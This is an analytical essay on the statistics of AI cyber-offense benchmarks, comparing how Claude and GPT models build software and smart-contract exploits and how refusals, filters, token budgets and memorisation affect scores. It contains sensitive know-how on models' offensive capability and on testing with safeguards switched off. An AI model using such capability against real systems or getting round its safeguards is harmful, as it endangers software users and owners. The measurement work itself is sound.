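### Why 250 trials are not 250 independent observations

As with Xue and colleagues' 3,700 runs on 100 kernel flaws, repeated trials on the same bug add less information than trials on new ones. Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. When each cluster contains m trials, the loss of information is

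design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results are within a cluster. It is 0 when two trials from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 when all trials in a cluster have the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

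The Firefox benchmark has five trials for each starting category. If those are the clusters, Mythos Preview's 72.4% has the following 95% intervals:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 67% to 78% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 83 | 62% to 81% |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 59% to 83% |

Anthropic's system card doesn't give results for each category, so the real value of ρ is unknown. It may well be close to 0. Mythos Preview could abandon the category in the prompt and usually ended up with one of the same two bugs, so the starting category may have made little difference.

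In that case, 67% to 78% is a reasonable interval for how often Mythos Preview succeeds with this collection of crashes. Another thousand trials would narrow it, but they would provide almost no evidence of how the model would do with a different collection, because almost all of its successes would still depend on two bugs.

A bootstrap gives a rough estimate of that larger uncertainty. It draws a new sample at random from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over thousands of repetitions shows how much the original result depended on which items were in the sample. It matters whether the items drawn are trials or bugs. Drawing trials would keep giving results near 72%, because successes with the two bugs would dominate every sample.

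Suppose instead that each of the 50 categories is a separate bug, and that we draw new sets of 50 from them with replacement. Suppose Mythos Preview succeeds in 72.4% of trials when a set contains at least one of its two best bugs, and in 4.4% when it contains neither. The chance that a set contains neither is (48/50)^50, or about 13%. Mythos Preview would therefore score near 4% on about one set in eight and near 72% on the rest.

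The middle 95% of simulated scores runs from about 3% to 78%. The simulation is only an illustration, because some categories may share a bug and one of the two bugs may be easier to exploit. The number of bugs matters little. With 20 instead of 50, the chance of missing those two would be 12%.

### Four bugs against one

The difference between the models is much smaller when measured by the number of bugs each can exploit than by the number of successful trials. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview achieved full exploits with four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 did so with only one, and not reliably. That is a ratio of four to one, compared with about 90 to one for successful trials.

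The two ratios differ so much because the model can choose its bug. A model that can exploit only two of 50 bugs, but always recognises those two and never fails with them, would score 100% on this benchmark. It would score 4% if each trial required it to exploit the bug it had started from. ExploitBench avoids this problem by making each of its 41 bugs a separate task.

Four bugs against one is also weak statistical evidence of how the models would compare on new bugs. If Opus 4.6's one bug is among Mythos Preview's four, the models differ on three bugs. If the models were equally good, each of those three would be equally likely to favour either model, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time, which gives a p-value of 25%.

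However, Mythos Preview could probably exploit more than four of the bugs. The benchmark doesn't require a model to exploit every bug, so a model that has found a reliable one doesn't need to try the rest. Anthropic learned how Mythos Preview handled the others mainly by removing the two bugs it used most. Anthropic could better measure the model's range by removing the next two and repeating the test, or by restricting each trial to one bug.

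The results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview is far more reliable than Opus 4.6 at exploiting a few of these bugs. They also suggest that it can exploit more of the bugs, but this gain is much smaller and less certain. Reliability matters more when an attacker has many unpatched bugs to choose from, because the attacker needs only one that works and a model that reliably picks the easiest is very useful. Once developers have fixed the easiest bugs, the attacker needs a model that can exploit harder ones, and Mythos Preview did so in only about one trial in 23.

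### Newer models on the same test

Anthropic has kept using the benchmark for later models, with the same 250 trials. The next table combines its figures for them with the earlier results:

| Model | Full exploits | At least partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (0.8%) | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 (72.4%) | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 (8.8%) | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 (88.4%) | 90.0% |
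| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52.4%) | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 (98.0%) | at least 98.0% |

The last column shows that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reached at least partial control about equally often. Of the trials that got that far, Mythos 5 completed the exploit in 98%, Opus 5 in 60% and Opus 4.8 in only 13%. Anthropic says that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity, and that the model has become better at finding vulnerabilities but is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

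The Mythos 5.1 system card describes the similar rates of partial control as similarity in "vulnerability identification", which is misleading because the test supplies the crashes.

Small differences in the table may not reflect real differences between the models. In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's result slightly stronger than Sonnet 4.6's, with partial control in 33 trials against 22. Even if the trials were independent, the p-value for that difference would be about 15%. The Sonnet 4.6 figure is also twice the 4.4% that the unofficial summary gives for the earlier chart, and Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may have run the model again, or the summary may be wrong.

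In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues published a detailed account of how Opus 4.6 had exploited one of the Firefox bugs. The newer models may also have had an advantage over Opus 4.6 because a model trained on later data could have learned from this account. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions for exploiting older bugs in the Linux kernel. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Firefox bug in the published account is one of the two that Mythos Preview relied on, or whether the account affected later scores.

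The newer models' scores all come from tests with Anthropic's safeguards turned off. Sonnet 5 scored zero with its default safeguards on. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, usually passes requests that its safeguards flag to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic expects it to perform almost the same as that model on cybersecurity tasks. The 98% score shows what someone with unrestricted access to Mythos 5.1 could do.

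Mythos 5.1 failed in only five trials, compared with 29 for Mythos 5. The difference is too large to be chance on this set of crashes, but a score this high leaves almost no room for a later model to improve. For Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports neither the number of distinct bugs exploited nor a score without the two easiest bugs. Mythos 5.1 could have reached 98% by exploiting many more bugs than Mythos Preview, or by exploiting the same two more reliably.

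## ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the choice of test set

In the Firefox test, a model could look through all the crashes and choose the easiest, so two bugs accounted for almost all of Mythos Preview's successes. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two of Anthropic's other tests make each flaw a separate task, which shows how many different flaws a model can handle. The gap between models varies by test. In ExploitBench's common harness, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on none, while in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

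### ExploitBench: 41 flaws in one browser engine

A model has 300 turns to build an exploit for each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws in V8. A turn is one round of thinking followed by a tool call. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a time limit would penalise models with slow servers and a spending limit would penalise expensive ones. Under the turn limit, the average run cost $204 for Mythos Preview, $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Claude Opus 4.7, so one Mythos Preview run cost as much as almost seven Opus 4.7 runs.

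Each model made three attempts at every bug with a plain prompt. It made three more in a variant where the harness reminded it to submit something if it had gone 50 turns without submitting, to wrap up once three quarters of its turns were gone, or to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs in the plain variant and 16 in the other. Cheng and colleagues pool the two and report 21 of 41, so it succeeded on 13 bugs in both variants. The pooled figure counts a bug if any of six attempts succeeded, rather than any of three. None of the other eight models ran its own code in either variant.

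The reminders had much larger effects on the lower rungs of the ladder. With them, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because connection failures ended more of its runs. Which of the two models came out ahead therefore depended on the variant used.

The tier matters even more. These are the numbers of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage at least once in three plain attempts:

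| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview triggered about 1.5 times as many bugs as Opus 4.7 and had almost three times as many successes at the next stage. The last row has no ratio because Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 bugs and the other models on none. A model that fails on all 41 bugs could still have a true success rate of up to about 7% on bugs of this kind, so this result doesn't prove that the other models lack the ability altogether.

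Counting the best of three attempts also raises the score. On the 18 bugs where Mythos Preview succeeded at least once, its median was two successes in three attempts. If the average was close to that, a single attempt at a randomly chosen bug succeeded about 29% of the time, compared with the headline 44%.

### ExploitGym: the intended bug, any bug, and defences

ExploitGym has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model gets one two-hour attempt at each flaw. Models run in the harness their developer recommends, except GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, which runs in Claude Code. The main results come from software with standard defences switched off, including the V8 sandbox and address randomisation, which moves a program's memory around so that an attacker can't predict where things are.

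After the main test, Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. The results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | Intended bug | Any bug | Intended bug, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Mythos Preview had 10.5 times as many successes as Opus 4.6 when only the intended bug counted, and 6.3 times as many when any bug counted. It had 31% more successes than GPT-5.5 on the intended bug, 8% more on any bug, and more than twice as many with defences on. The last column is a minimum for every model, because nobody repeated the tasks that had failed the first time.

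The intended-bug count is better for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, while the any-bug count is better for judging what an attacker could do, since an attacker can use whichever bug works. Wang and colleagues found that the models usually switched to a more powerful flaw near the one they had been given. In rarer cases, a model abandoned the assigned bug as useless and searched the program for another, sometimes by fuzzing. The any-bug count therefore includes some vulnerability discovery, which ExploitGym did not set out to measure.

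The defences help explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better on ExploitGym than on ExploitBench. ExploitBench always leaves the V8 sandbox on. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 27 V8 bugs with the defences off but only 3 with them on.

The mix of software in the test set also affects the result. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel bugs and Mythos Preview 12, though the difference could be chance (p is about 10%). Mythos Preview led in the other two groups of software, and its lead was largest in absolute terms on ordinary programs, which make up more than half of the tasks. Weighting the three groups equally would shrink its overall lead over GPT-5.5 from 31% to about 19%.

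A longer time limit would favour Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6. Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour.

### From a patch to a crash

Xiao and colleagues tested six Claude models on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model received the patch, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers removed Mozilla's test for the bug, which might have given away the answer. As in CyberGym, the model had to write a PoC that crashed only the old version. Each attempt could use up to three million tokens. Pu and colleagues had set a similar task with Linux kernel patches.

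In three attempts per patch, Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once on 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. By this count, Mythos Preview succeeded on 1.3 times as many patches as Opus 4.8.

Xiao and colleagues then gave the three best models 50 attempts at each patch. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one. A patch that a model solves 30% of the time has a 66% chance of counting as solved in a best-of-three score but almost no chance of being solved in all 50 attempts, though both measures describe the model fairly.

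The models next tried to turn PoCs into exploits, again with three attempts each. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each.

### Twelve contracts and $35 million

SCONE-bench tests models on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. A model has to both find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit that steals its funds in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose real-world exploitation became public after January 1, 2026. Models had eight attempts at each contract, and only the best counted. The score is the total dollar value stolen, using the exchange rate on the day of each real attack.

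Mythos Preview stole $35 million, and the next model stole about $20 million. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. Most of the gap in money stolen came from contracts that other models failed to exploit at all. Only Mythos Preview exploited the Makina contract, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited the Truebit contract.

Scoring models by dollars can produce very different results from counting successful exploits. In an invented set of 12 contracts, one holds $20 million and the other eleven hold $1 million each. A model that exploits all 12 scores $31 million, and one that misses only the large contract scores $11 million. The first has 2.8 times the revenue but only 9% more successes. A third model that exploits only the large contract would score $20 million, more than the model that exploited the other eleven.

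Unlike a count of exploits, a dollar total reflects how much of a contract's funds each exploit drains. But it also depends on token prices and on which contracts are in the set. Cheng and colleagues give a 90% interval from a bootstrap. With 12 contracts, a random resample has a 35% chance, (11/12)^12, of leaving out any particular one, so an interval for the total will be very wide if one contract holds much of the money. The same applies to their estimate that simulated revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

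### Comparing models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing only their totals wastes information. The tasks that both solve or both fail say nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one model solves. If the models were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Suppose the better model alone solves b tasks and the other alone solves c. The p-value is twice the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

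p = 2 × [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

Here is an invented example. Two models attempt 100 tasks, and model A solves 40 while model B solves 30. Fisher's test, which treats the two sets of results as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 18% whatever the overlap. McNemar's test gives a different answer for each overlap:

| Solved by both | Only A | Only B | p-value |
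|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20% |

In the first case, A solves nearly every task that B solves and a dozen that B doesn't, which would be unlikely if the models were equally good. In the second, the models are good at different tasks, and the same ten-task lead could easily be luck.

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. They had 91 solved tasks in common, so Mythos Preview alone solved 66 and GPT-5.5 alone solved 29. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02%, compared with about 2% for Fisher's test on the totals. Mythos Preview's lead on this task list is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of its harness, and it treats tasks as independent even though many come from the same projects.

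The weaker model also solved 29 tasks that Mythos Preview did not, so running both would have solved 186. Some of those 29 may reflect luck, because each model had only one attempt at each task, and a second attempt by Mythos Preview would also have solved some new tasks.

Xiao and colleagues used too few patches for such precision. Mythos Preview solved 14 patches and Opus 4.8 solved 11, but even if the 14 included all 11, the p-value would be 25%. For eight exploits against two, the p-value is between 3% and 11%, depending on how much the two sets overlap. The difference between Mythos Preview's 14 patches and Opus 4.5's two is clear whatever the overlap, with a p-value of at most 0.4%.

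### Tasks that nobody can solve

Not every bug can give an attacker control of a program, and ExploitGym doesn't exclude the ones that can't. Most of its tasks have no known working exploit to prove that success is possible. Its developers told Epoch AI that they think 60% to 70% of the bugs allow code execution with the defences off. Epoch AI uses 65%, or about 584 tasks, as the maximum score.

| Model | Share of all 898 | Share of 584 thought solvable |
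|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The correction divides every model's score by the same number, so the ratio between two models stays the same. It does change how much room is left for improvement, which matters more as scores rise. The correction applies only to the intended-bug count, because a program whose assigned bug is useless may contain another that works, which makes the maximum for the any-bug count higher. With the defences on, the maximum is probably lower than 65%.

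So far, the models have together solved 239 tasks, counting the six-hour runs, so at least 27% of the list is solvable. The 65% figure is an expert estimate, and models could in principle exceed it by solving more tasks.

CyberGym is less able to distinguish strong models than its 1,507 tasks suggest. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the practical maximum is lower. The prompt doesn't make clear that the model must use the described flaw, and Anthropic has reported that leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time if any crash counts. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be valid crashes caused by a different bug.

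The best models' scores have therefore converged. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On 1,507 tasks, a gap of that size has a p-value of about 17% if we compare only the totals. A paired test might be more decisive, but it would require knowing which tasks each model solved.

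ExploitBench went from hard to saturated within months. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI has reported that on the public version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A perfect score sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, so two models that both score 100% could still differ greatly.

Harder tests can also saturate in one step. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Such a result shows a large improvement but doesn't measure its size, because the scores are at opposite ends of the scale.

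### Public bugs in the training data

All the bugs in CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym were public before the tests, so a model may have seen the bug report, the patch or a finished exploit during training. This would distort a comparison most when one model's training data ends later than another's, because the newer model would have seen more of this material.

ExploitBench makes copying difficult by rerunning submissions with a different memory layout, and 429 that relied on fixed addresses failed. But Lee and Brumley saw models recall general techniques, much as a human expert would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run. In at least one case, Mythos Preview went beyond recall by carrying out an unpublished plan that Lee had once discussed privately with another exploit developer and dismissed as too complex.

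Wang and colleagues note that complete exploits for most of ExploitGym's bugs are not widely available. The kernel tasks are a partial exception, since some come from a Google competition that publishes the winning exploits. The AI judge is supposed to reject a run that reproduces a public exploit.

A firmer solution is to use only bugs made public after the models' training data ends. SCONE-bench does so, and Xiao and colleagues did the same in a second test with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026. Without the source code, Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and Opus 4.8 with 15. Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine with eight, and Opus 4.8 with none. As with the Firefox patches, Mythos Preview had a small lead in crashes and a large one in exploits. Memorisation can't explain this lead, since no model could have seen these bugs in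 training.

OpenAI has built an internal version of ExploitBench from recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it, compared with 100% on the public version, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a Korean analysis of OpenAI's announcement and system card. Some of the drop may be because the model had memorised public bugs. The recent bugs may also be harder, because experts knew or strongly suspected that the public version's 41 bugs were exploitable. Testers could separate the two explanations by comparing scores on old and new bugs of similar difficulty, or by testing a model whose training data ends before both sets.

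### Refusals and safeguards

A model can fail because it won't do the task. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add filters that block dangerous requests. Approved researchers can often have the filters switched off, but the trained refusals remain.

In ExploitGym, with the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Leaving refused tasks out of the total barely changes the scores. GPT-5.4's 54 successes are 6.0% of all 898 tasks and 6.3% of the 862 it didn't refuse.

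Filters have a much larger effect. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the model before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. With the filters on, the same model would have scored zero instead of 120.

OpenAI's security models show the same effect in reverse. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes a test of how many risky but authorised security requests each model completed. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2%, even with access meant for approved defenders. This result is weak evidence of skill, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to refuse less.

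Refusals may also affect a comparison that OpenAI published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux bugs, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. If Sol refused to work on some of the bugs, the ratio of 5.7 to one exaggerates the difference in ability. A count of refusals alongside the successes would show whether it did.

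Testers should count refusals as failures if the score is meant to estimate what a member of the public could do with a model. To estimate what the model could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards, they need to turn the safeguards off and report any remaining refusals separately.

### Who ran the tests

Anthropic built SCONE-bench and the patch tests and ran them on its own models. Both academic benchmarks also relied on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which is not public. Lee and Brumley write that they conducted all the ExploitBench experiments. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. A program grades ExploitBench, so outsiders can use the submitted exploits to check the results, whoever ran the models.

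In ExploitGym, Anthropic ran both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so the comparison of 157 with 15 involves one company, one harness and one judging method. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is between models and their harnesses together, because GPT-5.5 worked in OpenAI's Codex and Mythos Preview in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions, although Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts.

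The judging differed too. For most models, two AI judges decided whether an exploit had used the intended bug, and people resolved disagreements. Anthropic's runs had only a Claude judge. Wang and colleagues checked their judges against human experts on 58 exploits. The judge based on GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, and the one based on Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that had used a different bug. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it rests on two mistakes, but errors on this scale would leave Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5.

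### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI combined the fifteen or so benchmarks it had collected into one index, adapting a method it uses for AI models in general. The general method gives each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and looks for the values that best reproduce the published scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

This helps with saturated tests. Suppose one model's ability is half a point below a benchmark's difficulty, another's is half a point above it, and the slope is 1. They would score 38% and 62%. On a benchmark four points easier, the same models would score 97% and 99%. The method can attribute both gaps to the same one-point difference in ability. It also works when some models haven't taken every test.

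On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). If the trend had continued, an ordinary leading model would have reached the same level around November 2026 (July 2026 to May 2027). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The estimate applies to the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026. Some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version and found the two about equal. Others had used benchmarks that were close to saturation. Epoch AI thinks these two facts explain much of the public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was a large advance.

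The interval is wide even though the index draws on many tests, and it still leaves out some sources of error. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, so problems with those tests also affect the estimated lead. The index also combines scores from one attempt with scores from eight or more, and results from different harnesses. Epoch AI checked one assumption, the maximum possible ExploitGym score, and found that its conclusions hold for any value of 50% or more. Because most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, the seven-month lead is weak evidence of how good Mythos Preview is at finding new flaws.

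### What 48.5% on ExploitGym means

The highest ExploitGym score OpenAI has reported is 48.5%, for *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it released to approved security teams on November 5, 2026. That is 2.8 times Mythos Preview's 17.5%, but the comparison is fair only if both models were tested on the same tasks with the same time limit. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives neither the time limit nor the number of tasks.

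OpenAI probably used the full list of 898 tasks, because two of its scores match whole numbers of successes out of 898. The system card's more precise score for GPT-6 Astra, 42.43%, is 381 of 898, and a score of 25.95% that OpenAI published in June is 233 of 898. With one attempt per task, only about one in eleven percentages with two decimals is possible, so both scores are unlikely to match by chance. GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% doesn't match, because 435 successes would round to 48.4% and 436 to 48.6%. OpenAI may have rounded 48.55% down, or averaged several attempts.

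The time limit is harder to infer, and OpenAI's own scores suggest that its procedure has changed:

| Published | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, or a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 25.95% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, default safeguards | 0% |
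| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, fewer refusals | 42.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

Machine Heart attributes the 25.95% to GPT-5.5, while CyberMaterial, a security news site, attributes it to a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. If Machine Heart is right, OpenAI's procedure gave almost twice the score that Wang and colleagues measured for the same model. The later figures are also inconsistent. According to Penligent, OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.5-Cyber. But GPT-5.6-Cyber's November score of 32.1% is lower than the 39.5% from June. The scores from different months can't all come from the same procedure, so we can't tell how much of the 2.8-fold difference from Mythos Preview is due to the model.

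OpenAI's November scores are safer to compare with each other. GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber. If 65% of the tasks are solvable, it solved about 75% of those (69% to 81% across the developers' range for the solvable share), compared with 49% for the older model. Counting only solvable tasks makes the improvement look larger, because the failure rate fell by about a quarter on all tasks but by half on the solvable ones.

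Security training added 6.1 points of that gain, less than half. PyTorchKR points out that GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, already scored 10.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Cyber once it refused less.

With defences on, Astra scored 29.69% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 36.94%. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 898, so OpenAI either used a different number of tasks or averaged repeated attempts. The defences may therefore not explain all of the drop from the main scores.

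Whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Cyber scores higher depends on the test. In FrontierCyber, a set of harder challenges from the testing company Irregular, Astra solved 96 of 288 and GPT-6 Cyber solved 90, a difference small enough to be chance. In a new OpenAI test of attacks on remote servers, GPT-6 Cyber solved 18 of 19 tasks (94.7%), while Astra scored zero because it refused every task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on shorter exploitation exercises, so its zero on OpenAI's test is not evidence that it lacks the skill.

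## Larger token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off within half an hour while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, so the gap between them depended on the time limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a similar effect with token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues at the institute analysed two of its cybersecurity tests in a June 2026 paper that also covers software engineering, mathematics and medicine.

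The first test has 71 capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, a model has to break into a system, take apart a program or defeat some cryptography to obtain a secret string. Ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026), made five attempts at every task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. Five models made five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

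Experts built weaknesses into both tests for the models to find. The scores therefore measure skill at finding and exploiting those weaknesses, which is different from discovering unknown flaws in real software.

A budget of 50 million tokens is smaller than it sounds, because the model rereads its conversation at every turn and all of that reading counts. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with the model's own summary of it. This technique, called compaction, lets an attempt continue far beyond what the model can read at once.

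### How to build and read a success curve

A success curve shows how a model's score depends on its budget. For every attempt that succeeds, the testers note how many tokens the model had used when it first reached the solution. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is

S(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

Failed attempts count in the denominator but not the numerator. One set of long attempts also gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the model would have worked the same way with that budget.

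Here is an invented example. Models A and B each make one attempt at the same ten tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. A succeeds after 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 million tokens and fails the other six tasks. B succeeds after 0.6, 1.1, 1.8, 2.4, 6, 14, 22 and 41 million tokens and fails two. Their curves pass through these points:

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 10% |
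| 2.5 million | 40% | 40% |
| 10 million | 40% | 50% |
| 50 million | 40% | 80% |

A would look better with a cap of 1 million tokens, the two would tie at 2.5 million, and B would score twice as high as A at 50 million.

Extra effort tends to close the gap between two models on tasks that both can solve, such as Heelan's kernel bug, where a hundred attempts would almost close it. But it tends to open a gap on tasks that only one of them can solve. In the invented example, the extra tokens help only B, because A can't solve the remaining tasks within the cap. Such a gap may close again if a still larger budget lets A solve more tasks, since B can't score above 100%.

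Success curves usually show the token budget on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where every doubling takes up the same distance. A straight line then means that each doubling adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI found roughly this pattern on its cyber tasks. In its hypothetical example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about five points per doubling. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

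### Where the curves level off

A curve that is still rising at the cap gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues say that a curve has levelled off if, at the cap, it gains less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate the gain from the last doubling of the budget:

(S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve has levelled off if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

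All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks. Each model made 355 attempts, so one success is worth 0.28 percentage points, and a model needed only two more successes between 25 and 50 million tokens to count as still improving. The finding shows that the cap cut off some successes, but not how many. The March experiment, which AISI ran with Irregular, gives a better idea of the number. In that experiment, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

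In nearly every pair of models, the newer one scored higher at 50 million tokens, and its score rose more steeply as the token budget grew. Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets, though this pattern was less consistent.

The score on The Last Ones is the number of steps completed. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens.

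Of the five models in the June study, the oldest (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the newest (Mythos Preview) had levelled off by 100 million tokens, and the other three were still improving. One further step in any of a model's five attempts would have counted as improvement, so neither of these two can have completed a new step in the second half of its budget. McFadyen and colleagues think they levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have met steps it could not do, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the 32-step attack and had little room left to improve.

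However, five attempts over one doubling are weak evidence of a real limit. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI expected performance on its simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, succeeds more often on tasks that older models could already solve, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. They measure reliability and efficiency only on tasks within each model's reach.

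For each measure, they fitted a straight line through the results of all ten models, with release date running from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest. The fitted changes on the capture-the-flag tasks, for a task of average difficulty, are:

| Measure | Coefficient | Change from April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of tasks solved at least twice in five attempts | +0.488 | up 49 percentage points |
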